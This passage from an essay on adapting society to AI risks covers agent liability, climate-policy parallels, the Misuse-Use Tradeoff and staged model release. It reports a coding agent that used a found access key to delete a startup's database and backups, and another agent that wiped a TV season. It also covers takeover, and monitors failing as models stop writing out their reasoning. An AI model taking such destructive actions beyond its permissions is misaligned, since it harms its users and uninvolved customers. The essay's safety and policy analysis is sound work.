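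Someone has to reverse the payments to get the money back. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions and social networks can take down posts, but many other services have no way to undo what an agent did. Online shops may resist adding one, because they can't plan their stock if customers' agents keep cancelling orders. Easy reversal could also make owners and developers careless, since others would bear the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest offering reversal only to owners who pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. Reversal also can't undo physical harm, such as an injury caused by an agent controlling a robot.

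Liability matters most to people harmed by an agent they never chose to use. Identifying the agent's owner doesn't settle whether the owner, deployer or developer should pay, and Chan and colleagues leave that question open. One reasonable rule would require the owner to compensate the victim first, then let the owner recover the money from a supplier whose product was at fault. The victim wouldn't have to work out which company caused the failure, just as a British scam victim doesn't have to work out how two banks should split the cost of a refund.

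In the one case that *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* examines, the deployer's public promises are weakest on remedy. The researchers searched 21 Microsoft documents for evidence on 16 indicators. Coverage was strongest on agents' identities, tests of their capabilities, and security products, and weaker on obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, remediation for people harmed, public disclosure of incidents, and limits fixed in advance. Microsoft's research discussed reversing agents' actions, but its commitments didn't go that far.

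Microsoft may do more than it publishes, and other companies may differ. But the pattern makes commercial sense, because a company can sell identity controls but would only lose money by agreeing to compensate strangers. Customers who want shutdown and compensation terms may have to negotiate them into the contract, and people outside the contract would need the law to protect them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

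An accident at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, shows which of these measures work when an agent acts quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login details and deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

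The outage lasted 30 hours. Rental businesses, which hadn't chosen to use the agent, lost access to their bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered its data two days later. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent had found an access key in the company's code and deleted the backups too. These details are less certain because they come from a later blog post.

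When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the model listed the safety rules it had broken, reportedly including one against destructive actions without permission. The list is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything after the fact.

| Type | Measure | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fining PocketOS | Hardly, since the company already had its customers to lose |
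| Avoidance | Making the agent's suppliers pay part of the loss | Possibly, if it had led them to add safeguards earlier |
| Defence | Giving the agent a key that can't delete | Yes, provided it couldn't find another key |
| Defence | Requiring a person to confirm deletions | Yes, provided the agent couldn't confirm them itself |
| Defence | Giving the agent an identifier | No, since everyone knew whose agent it was |
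| Remedy | A shutdown button | No, since nobody could have pressed it in time |
| Remedy | A backup the agent couldn't reach | Yes, by shortening the outage |
| Remedy | Compensating the rental businesses | Yes, for their financial losses |

A written instruction only makes a deletion less likely, while a restricted key prevents it. Chan and colleagues class instructions to a model as changes to the AI system itself, so by their standard the instruction that failed at PocketOS was not adaptation. The safeguards that would have helped most, such as a restricted key, do count as adaptation.

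Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. It made much the same mistake as the agent at PocketOS, but PocketOS got its data back. A copy of the season on a disconnected drive would have made the deletion a minor setback.

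### Is making AI behave well a form of adaptation?

Bernardi and colleagues also list heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people can't supervise them, as a defence against loss of control. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of adaptation, which holds AI capabilities fixed. They class training a model to refuse harmful requests as a capability-modifying intervention. Training a model not to delete databases without permission is the same kind of work, and the same developers do it at the same stage.

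Someone could count such training as adaptation because it changes what a model tends to do without changing what it can do. Training a model to refuse requests also does this, so they would have to count that as adaptation too.

Chan and colleagues distinguish more clearly between changes to an AI system and changes to its surroundings, and count only changes to the surroundings as adaptation. In their traffic analogy, driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts change the road. On this view, using a second AI model to check an agent's actions is adaptation, but retraining the agent is not.

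The distinction matters to a hospital that buys an agent, because the hospital can't retrain the model. If its safety plan depends on the agent behaving as intended, it is relying on the developer's work, so the hospital should plan separately for when that work fails.

### Takeover and failing monitors

Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from the argument for using adaptation buffers. Toner is much less confident that adaptation will help against takeover, because humans have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

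Another reason for doubt is that a buffer works by giving defenders time before attackers get the capability. If the danger comes from the most advanced model itself, it begins the day the developer first runs that model, perhaps before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

Companies can still learn something from accidents with weaker agents. The restricted keys and approval steps that would have protected PocketOS would also hinder a more capable agent. But nobody knows how well they would work against an agent trying to get around them, so preventing ordinary accidents is weak evidence that they would prevent a takeover.

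Defenders would at least want to notice such an agent early. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

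Approval steps, records and liability all depend on somebody being able to tell what an agent was doing. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If a record shows that an agent made a payment but not why, a court may struggle to tell whether the payment came from the owner's instruction or a fault in the model.

Some protections work even if no one understands the agent. An access key that doesn't permit deletion works regardless of what the agent is planning, and an offline backup survives anything the agent does online. As monitoring gets less reliable, companies should rely more on such measures and give agents fewer permissions. Developers could also keep models' reasoning readable, with some loss of performance, but that would require changing the AI system itself, which the companies using it can't do.

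### When the institutions that should adapt grow weaker

To counter the gradual handover of decisions to AI, Bernardi and colleagues mostly suggest measures that need a government. For avoidance, a government could forbid automation in certain high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as it requires trials of new medicines. For defence, it could require human involvement in some decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. It could also have auditors examine AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and protect staff who report problems. For remedy, an agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, much as competition authorities step in when companies harm consumers.

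*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing work over to AI would weaken the governments that are supposed to control the handover. People have some influence over states and markets through voting and consumer choice, but also because states and markets need them. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US economic output, governments live largely on taxes from their citizens, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, a government could ignore its citizens more often. The paper compares such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue and has less need to keep its taxpayers content.

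Using one institution to repair another can move the problem from one to the other. If AI replaces most workers, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could use their money to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

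Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions could weaken, but they don't measure whether this is happening. Competition doesn't always defeat costly rules. Governments have required drug trials for decades, even though every trial delays profitable sales. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people won such rules while states still needed their work. If that is right, it is a reason to act early, while states still need people's work.

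Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, and that stopgaps may be useful steps towards something better. They suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest keeping laws simple enough for people to understand, and developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. The delegates would themselves have to be trustworthy, so this proposal depends on developers working out how to make AI behave as people wish.

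An organisation that hands decisions to AI can keep the ability to make them itself. Suppose a council had 100 caseworkers handling 5,000 benefit claims a week, then moved the work to software and kept only ten caseworkers. If the software fails, those ten can handle 500 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 4,500 a week while the council hires and trains replacements.

The council could instead keep 30 caseworkers and have them decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. That would keep them in practice and show where they disagree with the software. If the software failed, they could handle 1,500 claims a week, starting with those from people who could not otherwise pay their rent.

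## What climate policy shows about dividing effort

Keeping spare caseworkers costs money, as does nearly every other adaptive measure. Governments therefore have to decide how to divide their effort between adapting to AI and controlling which capabilities exist and who gets them. They have faced a similar choice over climate change since the 1980s.

In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues compare responses to AI with responses to climate change. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is like a capability-modifying intervention because it tackles the problem at its source. Flood defences and drought-resistant crops reduce the harm from the warming that still happens.

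### Two meanings of "mitigation"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines mitigation as cutting greenhouse gas emissions or enhancing the forests and other sinks that absorb them. Adaptation means adjusting to the actual or expected climate to "moderate or avoid harm or exploit beneficial opportunities", in the IPCC wording quoted in Climate Adaptation Platform's *Adaptation Gap Report Sees Finance Gap in Developing Countries*.

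In AI safety, "mitigation" usually means any measure that reduces a risk. An AI company's safety team would call a phishing filter a mitigation, but in climate researchers' terms it would be adaptation. Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain used "mitigate harm" for what society does after capabilities exist, which is nearly the opposite of the climate meaning.

### How adaptation became respectable

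Policymakers in the 1980s considered adaptation an important option, according to *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*. Many environmentalists later saw it as giving up. In a 1992 book, Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness.

Pielke and colleagues argued that emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, so some warming was already unavoidable. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions. Around Manila, the sea was rising by one to three millimetres a year, but people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year. Even halting emissions completely would have left most of that flood risk in place.

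By 2008 Gore had changed his mind. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him as saying that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention". IISD reports that by 2025, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, although 36 countries' plans were out of date.

Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, argues that the UN climate convention also creates a bias against adaptation by defining climate change as only the changes that people cause. Suppose a $10 million flood wall would prevent $15 million of damage, of which $3 million is due to human-caused warming. The town would gain $5 million by building it, but judged only as climate policy, the wall would lose $7 million because only the $3 million counts.

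The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A second approval for large payments stops fraudsters who imitate a director's voice, whether or not they use AI. The 2024 definition of adaptation covers only the harm from AI, so a company that uses it to decide what to buy should also count the other benefits.

### Does preparing weaken support for prevention?

Gore's earlier worry was about moral hazard, in which protection against a loss makes people less careful to prevent it. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, calls the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for emission cuts one of the most insidious in the debate, and psychologists have tested it.

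Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016), in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*, gave 800 people in Britain a text about either adapting to climate change or cutting emissions. The two kinds of text did not differ overall in their effect on attitudes to emission cuts. The adaptation texts seemed to engage people who had been less concerned, and the emissions texts seemed to engage those already worried. Everyone read one kind of text or the other, so the experiment can't show how either compares with reading nothing.

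Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) also found little evidence that learning about adaptation reduces support for emission cuts. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found that thinking about adaptation in their own area made people more willing to cut emissions. This may be because planning for a flood makes the danger feel more real.

These studies measured ordinary people's attitudes soon after a brief exercise. A coal company has a financial reason to present sea walls as an alternative to emission cuts, whatever the public thinks. Bernardi and colleagues worry mainly about AI developers using society's preparations as an excuse for risky releases, and experiments on the public provide little evidence about that.

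### Where the money goes

Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of total climate finance goes to adaptation. The figure comes from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2021* (2023), which covers only money that developed countries provided or mobilised for developing countries. The report leaves out what countries spend at home and what companies invest without public help.

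Adaptation receives a small share of climate finance. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tracked $1,907 billion for emission cuts in 2024, $64 billion for adaptation and $36 billion for projects that did both.

| Money counted | Year | For adaptation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From developed to developing countries | 2021 | About $24 billion | 27% |
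| From developed to developing countries | 2024 | $34.7 billion | 25% |
| All tracked climate finance worldwide | 2024 | $64 billion | 3% |

The 2024 amount in the second row is from Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. According to OECD figures, the share of this money going to adaptation rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell. Between 2021 and 2024 the share fell while the amount grew by more than $10 billion, so the share alone is a poor measure of progress.

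Private investors and households provide 65% of the money for emission cuts, largely because the investment pays them back. A solar farm sells electricity, and an electric car saves its owner fuel. A flood wall protects everybody behind it but earns no revenue. Private sources provided only $3.8 billion of the tracked adaptation money in 2024.

The true figure is higher, because a farmer who switches to a hardier crop may not report it as climate spending. A count of AI adaptation would have the same problem, since few companies would record the cost of a second payment approval as spending on AI risk.

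*'The world is not ready'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of that. Governments have called for this support to triple by 2035. Even if it does, the resulting $85 billion to $120 billion would cover only 20% to 29% of the need after inflation. The estimate also leaves out the private sector's own needs, which could double it.

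A shortfall this large suggests that poorer countries should get more money for adaptation. But we can't work out the right division from the shortfall, the 27% or the 3%. For that, we need to know what each kind of effort costs and how much harm it prevents.

### Finding the cheapest mixture

Economists use models of the world economy and climate to look for the best division. One of the best known is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, added adaptation to it as a separate choice. Their version adds up three costs:

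total cost = emission cuts + adaptation + remaining damage

It calculates the last two like this:

damage without adaptation: G = 0.0012T + 0.0023T^2.32

remaining damage: R = G × (1 − P)

cost of adaptation: A = 0.115P^3.6

*T* is the warming since 1900 in degrees Celsius, and *P* is the share of damage that adaptation prevents. *G*, *R* and *A* are shares of the world's economic output.

The power of 3.6 means that adaptation starts cheap and soon becomes expensive, because people use the easiest measures first. Preventing 15% of the damage costs about 0.01% of output, while preventing 45% costs 52 times as much. If the curve continued, preventing all damage would cost 11.5% of output, far more than the damage from three degrees of warming. Further adaptation makes sense only while another dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of damage. In the model's best policy, adaptation prevents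 33% of the damage on average, and between 9% and 45% at different times.

Suppose that emission cuts could limit warming to two degrees instead of three, at a cost of 1% of output. That cost is invented, but everything else comes from the equations. All figures are rounded percentages of output.

| Policy | Emission cuts | Adaptation | Remaining damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
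| Adaptation only | 0 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Emission cuts only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 2.12 |

Combining emission cuts with adaptation costs least here, although each makes the other less valuable. Adapting to three degrees of warming saves 0.90% of output, but adapting to two degrees saves only 0.27%, because less damage is left to prevent. Adaptation likewise lowers the benefit of the emission cuts from 1.91% of output to 1.28%.

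The ability to adapt can change whether emissions cuts are worth making. If the cuts cost 1.5% of output, they would be worth making in a world that couldn't adapt, but in a world that could, adapting alone would cost less than adapting and making the full cut. A smaller cut might still be worthwhile, since the first reductions in emissions are the cheapest. De Bruin and colleagues argue for combining the two policies because each gets disproportionately expensive as people do more of it, so moderate amounts of both cost less than a great deal of one.

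In the model, emission cuts bring few benefits for the first 60 years because the climate responds slowly. Adaptation brings larger net benefits than emission cuts until 2140. A government that cares little about the distant future will therefore spend too much on adaptation and too little on cutting emissions.

The model's numbers are less reliable than its logic. At 1.5 degrees, its formula puts the damage at about 0.8% of world output, but Abraham and colleagues cite research suggesting that climate change has already made people in poorer countries 4% to 12% poorer. The model treats the world as one region, so it can't show differences between countries. It also leaves out irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and assumes that adaptation pays off within the decade, which isn't true of a sea wall.

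It also assumes that people know what they are adapting to. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) points out that nobody can predict local changes well enough to know which measures a place will need, or whether they will cost more than emission cuts. This uncertainty is another reason to cut emissions as well as adapt. A town can't design a wall for a flood nobody has foreseen, but less warming reduces the risk of such floods too.

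### Limits, and measures that backfire

The IPCC distinguishes between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, a solution exists but the people who need it can't get it, as when a farmer can't afford irrigation. At a hard limit, no action can prevent intolerable harm. Some coral reefs have reached hard limits because the water has become too warm for them.

The distinction between soft and hard limits is useful in AI too. A hospital scanner that will never get a security patch is a soft limit, because a hospital with more money could replace it. A leaked medical history is a hard limit, because no amount of money can make it private again. A planner who finds many soft limits should ask for a bigger budget.

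Maladaptation is a measure that increases the risk or shifts it to someone else. Suppose a town of 1,000 homes floods once every 20 years, an average of 50 flooded homes a year. A wall that holds back all but the once-in-a-century flood reduces the average to ten. But if the wall makes people feel safe and the town grows to 6,000 homes, the average rises to 60. Air conditioning can also backfire, because running it may add to the emissions that cause warming.

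Defences against AI can have similar effects. A social network that collects identity documents to keep out fake accounts creates a store of documents that criminals could steal. If a bank gives an AI agent access to every account to look for fraud, someone who takes control of the agent can do much more harm. To spot maladaptation in advance, a planner can ask what people will start doing once they feel protected, and what would happen if the protection then failed.

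### Loss and damage

Climate negotiators use "loss and damage" for harm that happens despite emission cuts and adaptation, such as the loss of a home to the sea. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund to help vulnerable countries respond to such harm. *Overshoot Demands a New Era of Adaptation, Loss and Damage* (Thomas, 2026) argues that responding to it has become more urgent as the world heads past 1.5 degrees of warming.

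This is the closest climate counterpart to remedy, though remedy is broader. It can include a hospital's backup generator, which climate planners would count as adaptation.

When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they specified that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. Payments into the loss and damage fund therefore don't depend on how much a country emits. Under Britain's scam refund rules, by contrast, a bank that lets through more fraud has to repay more. If AI companies paid into a fund for victims, flat contributions would help the victims but do little to make the companies careful. Contributions that rose with the harm from each company's products would also encourage care, provided that someone could trace the harm to the company responsible.

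### How far the comparison holds

Fraudsters and hackers adjust to defences, unlike floods or car crashes. In AD-DICE, the share of damage prevented depends only on how much people spend, but a defence that stops a third of attacks this year may stop far fewer next year. Spending on AI defence therefore has to include regular testing and replacement. The comparison with climate is closer for accidents, since a faulty agent that deletes a database usually isn't trying to defeat the backups.

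AI also reverses the timing. Emission cuts are slow to reduce harm, so adaptation accounts for most of the early reduction in damage in the climate model. A company can reduce AI risk immediately by withholding a model, while a hospital may take years to adapt by replacing its equipment. But withholding a model may help for only a few months, until someone else releases an equally capable one, whereas avoided carbon dioxide emissions stay out of the air. Much of adaptation to AI lasts longer but is slow, so a planner who copied the climate model's timetable would start adapting too late.

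AD-DICE sets policies in ten-year steps, and the OECD published its figures for 2021 near the end of 2023. Figures that old would be of little use for AI, because attackers might have a new capability by the time a government had counted last year's spending on defence against an earlier one.

The benefits differ as well. Solar power can supply the electricity people want without the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and it costs about 90% less than in 2010. The ability to find software flaws has no similarly harmless substitute, because attackers and defenders use the same skill. Restricting it can make adaptation harder, since the people repairing software lose a tool. Climate policy has a weaker version of this problem. De Bruin and colleagues cite a study of malaria which found that overly ambitious emission cuts could increase harm by leaving people less able to protect themselves. Their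 own model assumes that emission cuts and adaptation don't directly affect each other, which would be hard to defend for AI.

AI's role in a harm is also often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of greenhouse gases, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Climate economists disagree about the damage from three degrees of warming, but they can estimate it from temperature. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI capability, so no one can yet work out an ideal split between restriction and adaptation. An organisation can still apply the model's logic to smaller choices by starting with the cheapest measures of each kind and checking how much harm one leaves before paying for the next.

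Climate policy is most useful as a comparison for showing who can act. FERDI's *Climate finance for adaptation* contrasts adaptation, which targets local effects, with emission cuts, which have a global objective. A town that builds a flood wall is protected even if no other town builds one, but if it cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to others. Likewise, a hospital that buys security keys protects its own logins whatever AI companies or foreign governments decide.

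This advantage applies mostly to defence and remedy. Some forms of avoidance, such as DNA screening, need nearly everyone to take part. A government that can't get international agreement should therefore expect more from helping its hospitals and banks protect themselves than from controlling inputs that criminals can order from abroad.

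## Deciding when to restrict a capability and when to adapt to it

A hospital has no say over which AI models exist, so it can only adapt to them, but an AI company or a government can often choose to restrict them. It can filter a model's answers, check who the users are or hold the model back, but each of these measures also has drawbacks for honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and offer a way to calculate it.

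### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

The calculation multiplies two ratios:

tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misusing a capability divided by the total benefit from using it well. The targetedness ratio measures how well a restriction singles out the misuses:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each good use caught)

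If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit.

Suppose criminals do $50 million of harm a year with a model, and everyone else gets $100 million of benefit from it. The value ratio is 0.5. A filter halves the harm from 80% of misuses, but it also blocks 5% of good uses entirely. Its targetedness ratio is (80 ÷ 5) × (50 ÷ 100), or 8, so the tradeoff is 0.5 × 8, or 4. The filter averts $20 million of harm a year and costs honest users $5 million.

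The 2023 paper defines the targetedness ratio inconsistently, which could mislead someone applying the test. Its equation gives the ratio as described above, but its text inverts it, dividing the percentage fall in good use by the percentage fall in harm. The filter would then score 0.125 instead of 8, and a less targeted filter would score higher, so the equation is the version that makes sense. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, by Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, mentions the tradeoff without defining it.

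Both totals should include side effects. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful to everyone. Restrictions have side effects too. If academics lose access to the strongest models, outsiders will find fewer of those models' faults.

The formula leaves out what the filter costs to build and run, so a result above 1 isn't enough to justify it. If those costs come to $16 million a year, the filter in the example loses $1 million overall. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the net benefit. A narrow filter that averts $1 million of harm and costs honest users $100,000 scores 10, but it gains only $900,000, compared with $15 million for the broader filter, before the costs of building and running them.

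The calculation should count only the harm that would remain after adaptation. Suppose banks and email providers are about to introduce checks that will cut the harm from $50 million to $10 million. The filter would then avert only $4 million of harm and still cost honest users $5 million, so the company shouldn't install it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using calculations like this for catastrophic risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

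A planner can partly avoid this problem by calculating how likely the harm would have to be for a restriction to be worthwhile. Suppose a filter would prevent 40% of attacks that each do $10 billion of damage, and costs honest users $5 million a year. The filter is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in 800 a year. People who all think the chance is higher than that can agree to use the filter without agreeing on an exact figure. But if their estimates range from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the calculation can't settle whether to use it.

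### When restriction is justified

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that favour restriction: measures at other stages do too little, the potential harm is large, and a sufficiently precise restriction exists.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Nobody can reliably defend a city against them, so governments limit who gets them.

The harm from a capability can be large compared with its good uses, as with the nudification app DeepNude. When the good uses are worth more than the harm but the harm is still large in absolute terms, it makes sense to put more resources into designing a precise restriction.

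Developers can be more precise by looking at a user's whole record. They can learn little from a single request for a persuasive email, but they can investigate a user who asks for hundreds of messages that impersonate banks.

The paper's abstract joins the three conditions with "and", suggesting that a restriction must meet all of them, while the body treats them as factors that strengthen the case for restriction. Treating them as factors fits the formula better, because a large enough harm can justify a fairly blunt restriction.

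In 2021, two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to seek them instead. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only online, with a filter for very toxic compounds and an approval process for scientists who need those compounds to develop countermeasures.

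The harm could be severe, and it is hard to protect a whole population from poison. But the researchers had used public data and software, so a poisoner could build a similar program and avoid the filter. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it still helps to reduce the number of people who can do this. That is true, but any estimate of the filter's benefit should account for the people who avoid it. If half of all would-be poisoners build their own program instead, a filter that catches 80% of the misuse on the official service catches only 40% of the total.

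### Substitutes and complements

Restriction and adaptation can be substitutes, meaning that doing more of one lowers the value of doing more of the other, or complements, meaning that doing more of one raises that value.

If the expected loss is *L*, restriction removes a share *r* of it and adaptation removes a share *a* of what is left, then:

remaining loss = L × (1 − r) × (1 − a)

Here restriction saves L × r × (1 − a), where L is the expected loss, r is the share that restriction removes, and a is the share that adaptation prevents. This saving shrinks as a grows, so restriction and adaptation are substitutes. With an expected loss of $50 million, a restriction that removes 40% saves $20 million if nobody adapts, but only $4 million if adaptation prevents 80% of the loss. It can still be worth doing both, as in the climate model.

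Restriction complements adaptation when it delays a capability long enough for people to finish preparing. Suppose a hospital group needs 12 months to install a defence, but criminals will get a new capability in nine months and attack immediately. A successful attack would cost $50 million.

| | No delay | Company delays release by four months |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals don't prepare | $50 million lost | $50 million lost, four months later |
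| Hospitals start now | $50 million lost, because they finish too late | No loss |

In this extreme case, neither measure is worth much alone, but together they save $50 million. If criminals instead caused steady losses every month until the hospitals finished, a four-month delay would avoid four months of losses whether or not anyone prepared.

Records of who used a model also make police work more productive. Suppose the police investigate 1,000 cases of AI fraud a year and identify the offender in 1% of them. Doubling the number of investigations would identify ten more offenders. If a developer's records raised the success rate to 10%, doubling the investigations would identify 100 more. The developer can keep such records only while people use the model through its own service, so publishing the weights both spreads the capability and makes police work less productive.

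The economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972) drew a similar distinction in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, between measures that make a loss smaller and measures that make it less likely. They found that insurance is a substitute for the first kind but can be a complement to the second, provided the insurer charges careful customers less.

A company with a 10% chance of losing $1 million might pay a premium of $100,000 to insure against the full loss. Suppose it could halve the chance by spending $30,000 on prevention. If the insurer then cut the premium to $50,000, the company would gain $20,000 overall. If the premium stayed the same, the company would be $30,000 worse off. The same reasoning favours letting careful AI companies pay less into any fund for victims.

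### Buying time with staged release

In a staged release, a developer might give a model first to outside testers, then to organisations that maintain essential services and widely used software, then to customers who prove their identity, and then to everyone online. Publishing the weights should come last, if at all, because it is the only step the developer can't reverse.

The time this buys has an upper limit:

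time gained = the shorter of the planned delay and the time until someone else releases an equivalent model

If a developer plans to delay releasing a model for nine months but a rival releases an equal one after five months, the plan delays the capability's spread by only five months. Delay also harms honest users. If the model would bring them $100 million in benefits a year, withholding it from all of them for three months costs them $25 million.

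Giving more defenders early access protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. The developer can cut off an intruder from its online service, so it can tolerate a higher risk there than if it handed out copies of the weights.

It also matters who gets access first. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Such organisations may need money and staff more than access to a model.

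Ending a stage on a fixed date gives nobody a reason to check whether defenders used the time. But if a stage ends only when every hospital is ready, it may never end. A reasonable compromise is to end the stage when a target is met, such as patching 90% of affected machines, or at a deadline that the developer can extend only by publishing a reason.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* for nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, they would limit it. They consider the choice debatable when attackers have the advantage but the harm would stay local.

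They propose several ways to limit access. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where the chips go. Companies would protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, though the authors consider it implausible that the weights could be made safe from a superpower's spies. Companies would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could use capabilities that an anonymous user couldn't. Countries would agree never to release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's abilities.

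Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but rejects nonproliferation as a long-term goal because any given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner asks readers to imagine that building a bomb took less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

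Toner favours short, targeted delays, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Chip controls might also work against frontier projects that need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, though not against someone who has only eight.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The commentary concludes that export controls gain time, and that the main question is how to use it.

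Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most nonproliferation measures reduce safety in the long run. If only a few companies are allowed to build strong models, many products will depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as many computers running Windows were once vulnerable to the same worms. Few outsiders will be able to study the models closely. A single leak could also end the protection immediately. They recommend resilience instead, which means reducing both the chance that shocks cause harm and the severity of that harm.

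In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs stronger justification the more it addresses harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

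They also note that automatic tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a core part of their work. This is good evidence that a dangerous tool can end up helping defenders, but the benefit depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. In Project Glasswing, the maintainers of open-source software fell far behind on repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same problem in power and water systems, where software can go unrepaired for decades, though they think frequently updated programs such as Chrome can hold up better. The same capability could therefore pass their test for browsers and fail it for water systems.

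These positions overlap. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could also give defenders time to prepare. They disagree mainly about what to do when the delay ends. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep some capabilities restricted indefinitely, while the others would rely on the defenses prepared in the meantime.

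### Slowing the frontier itself

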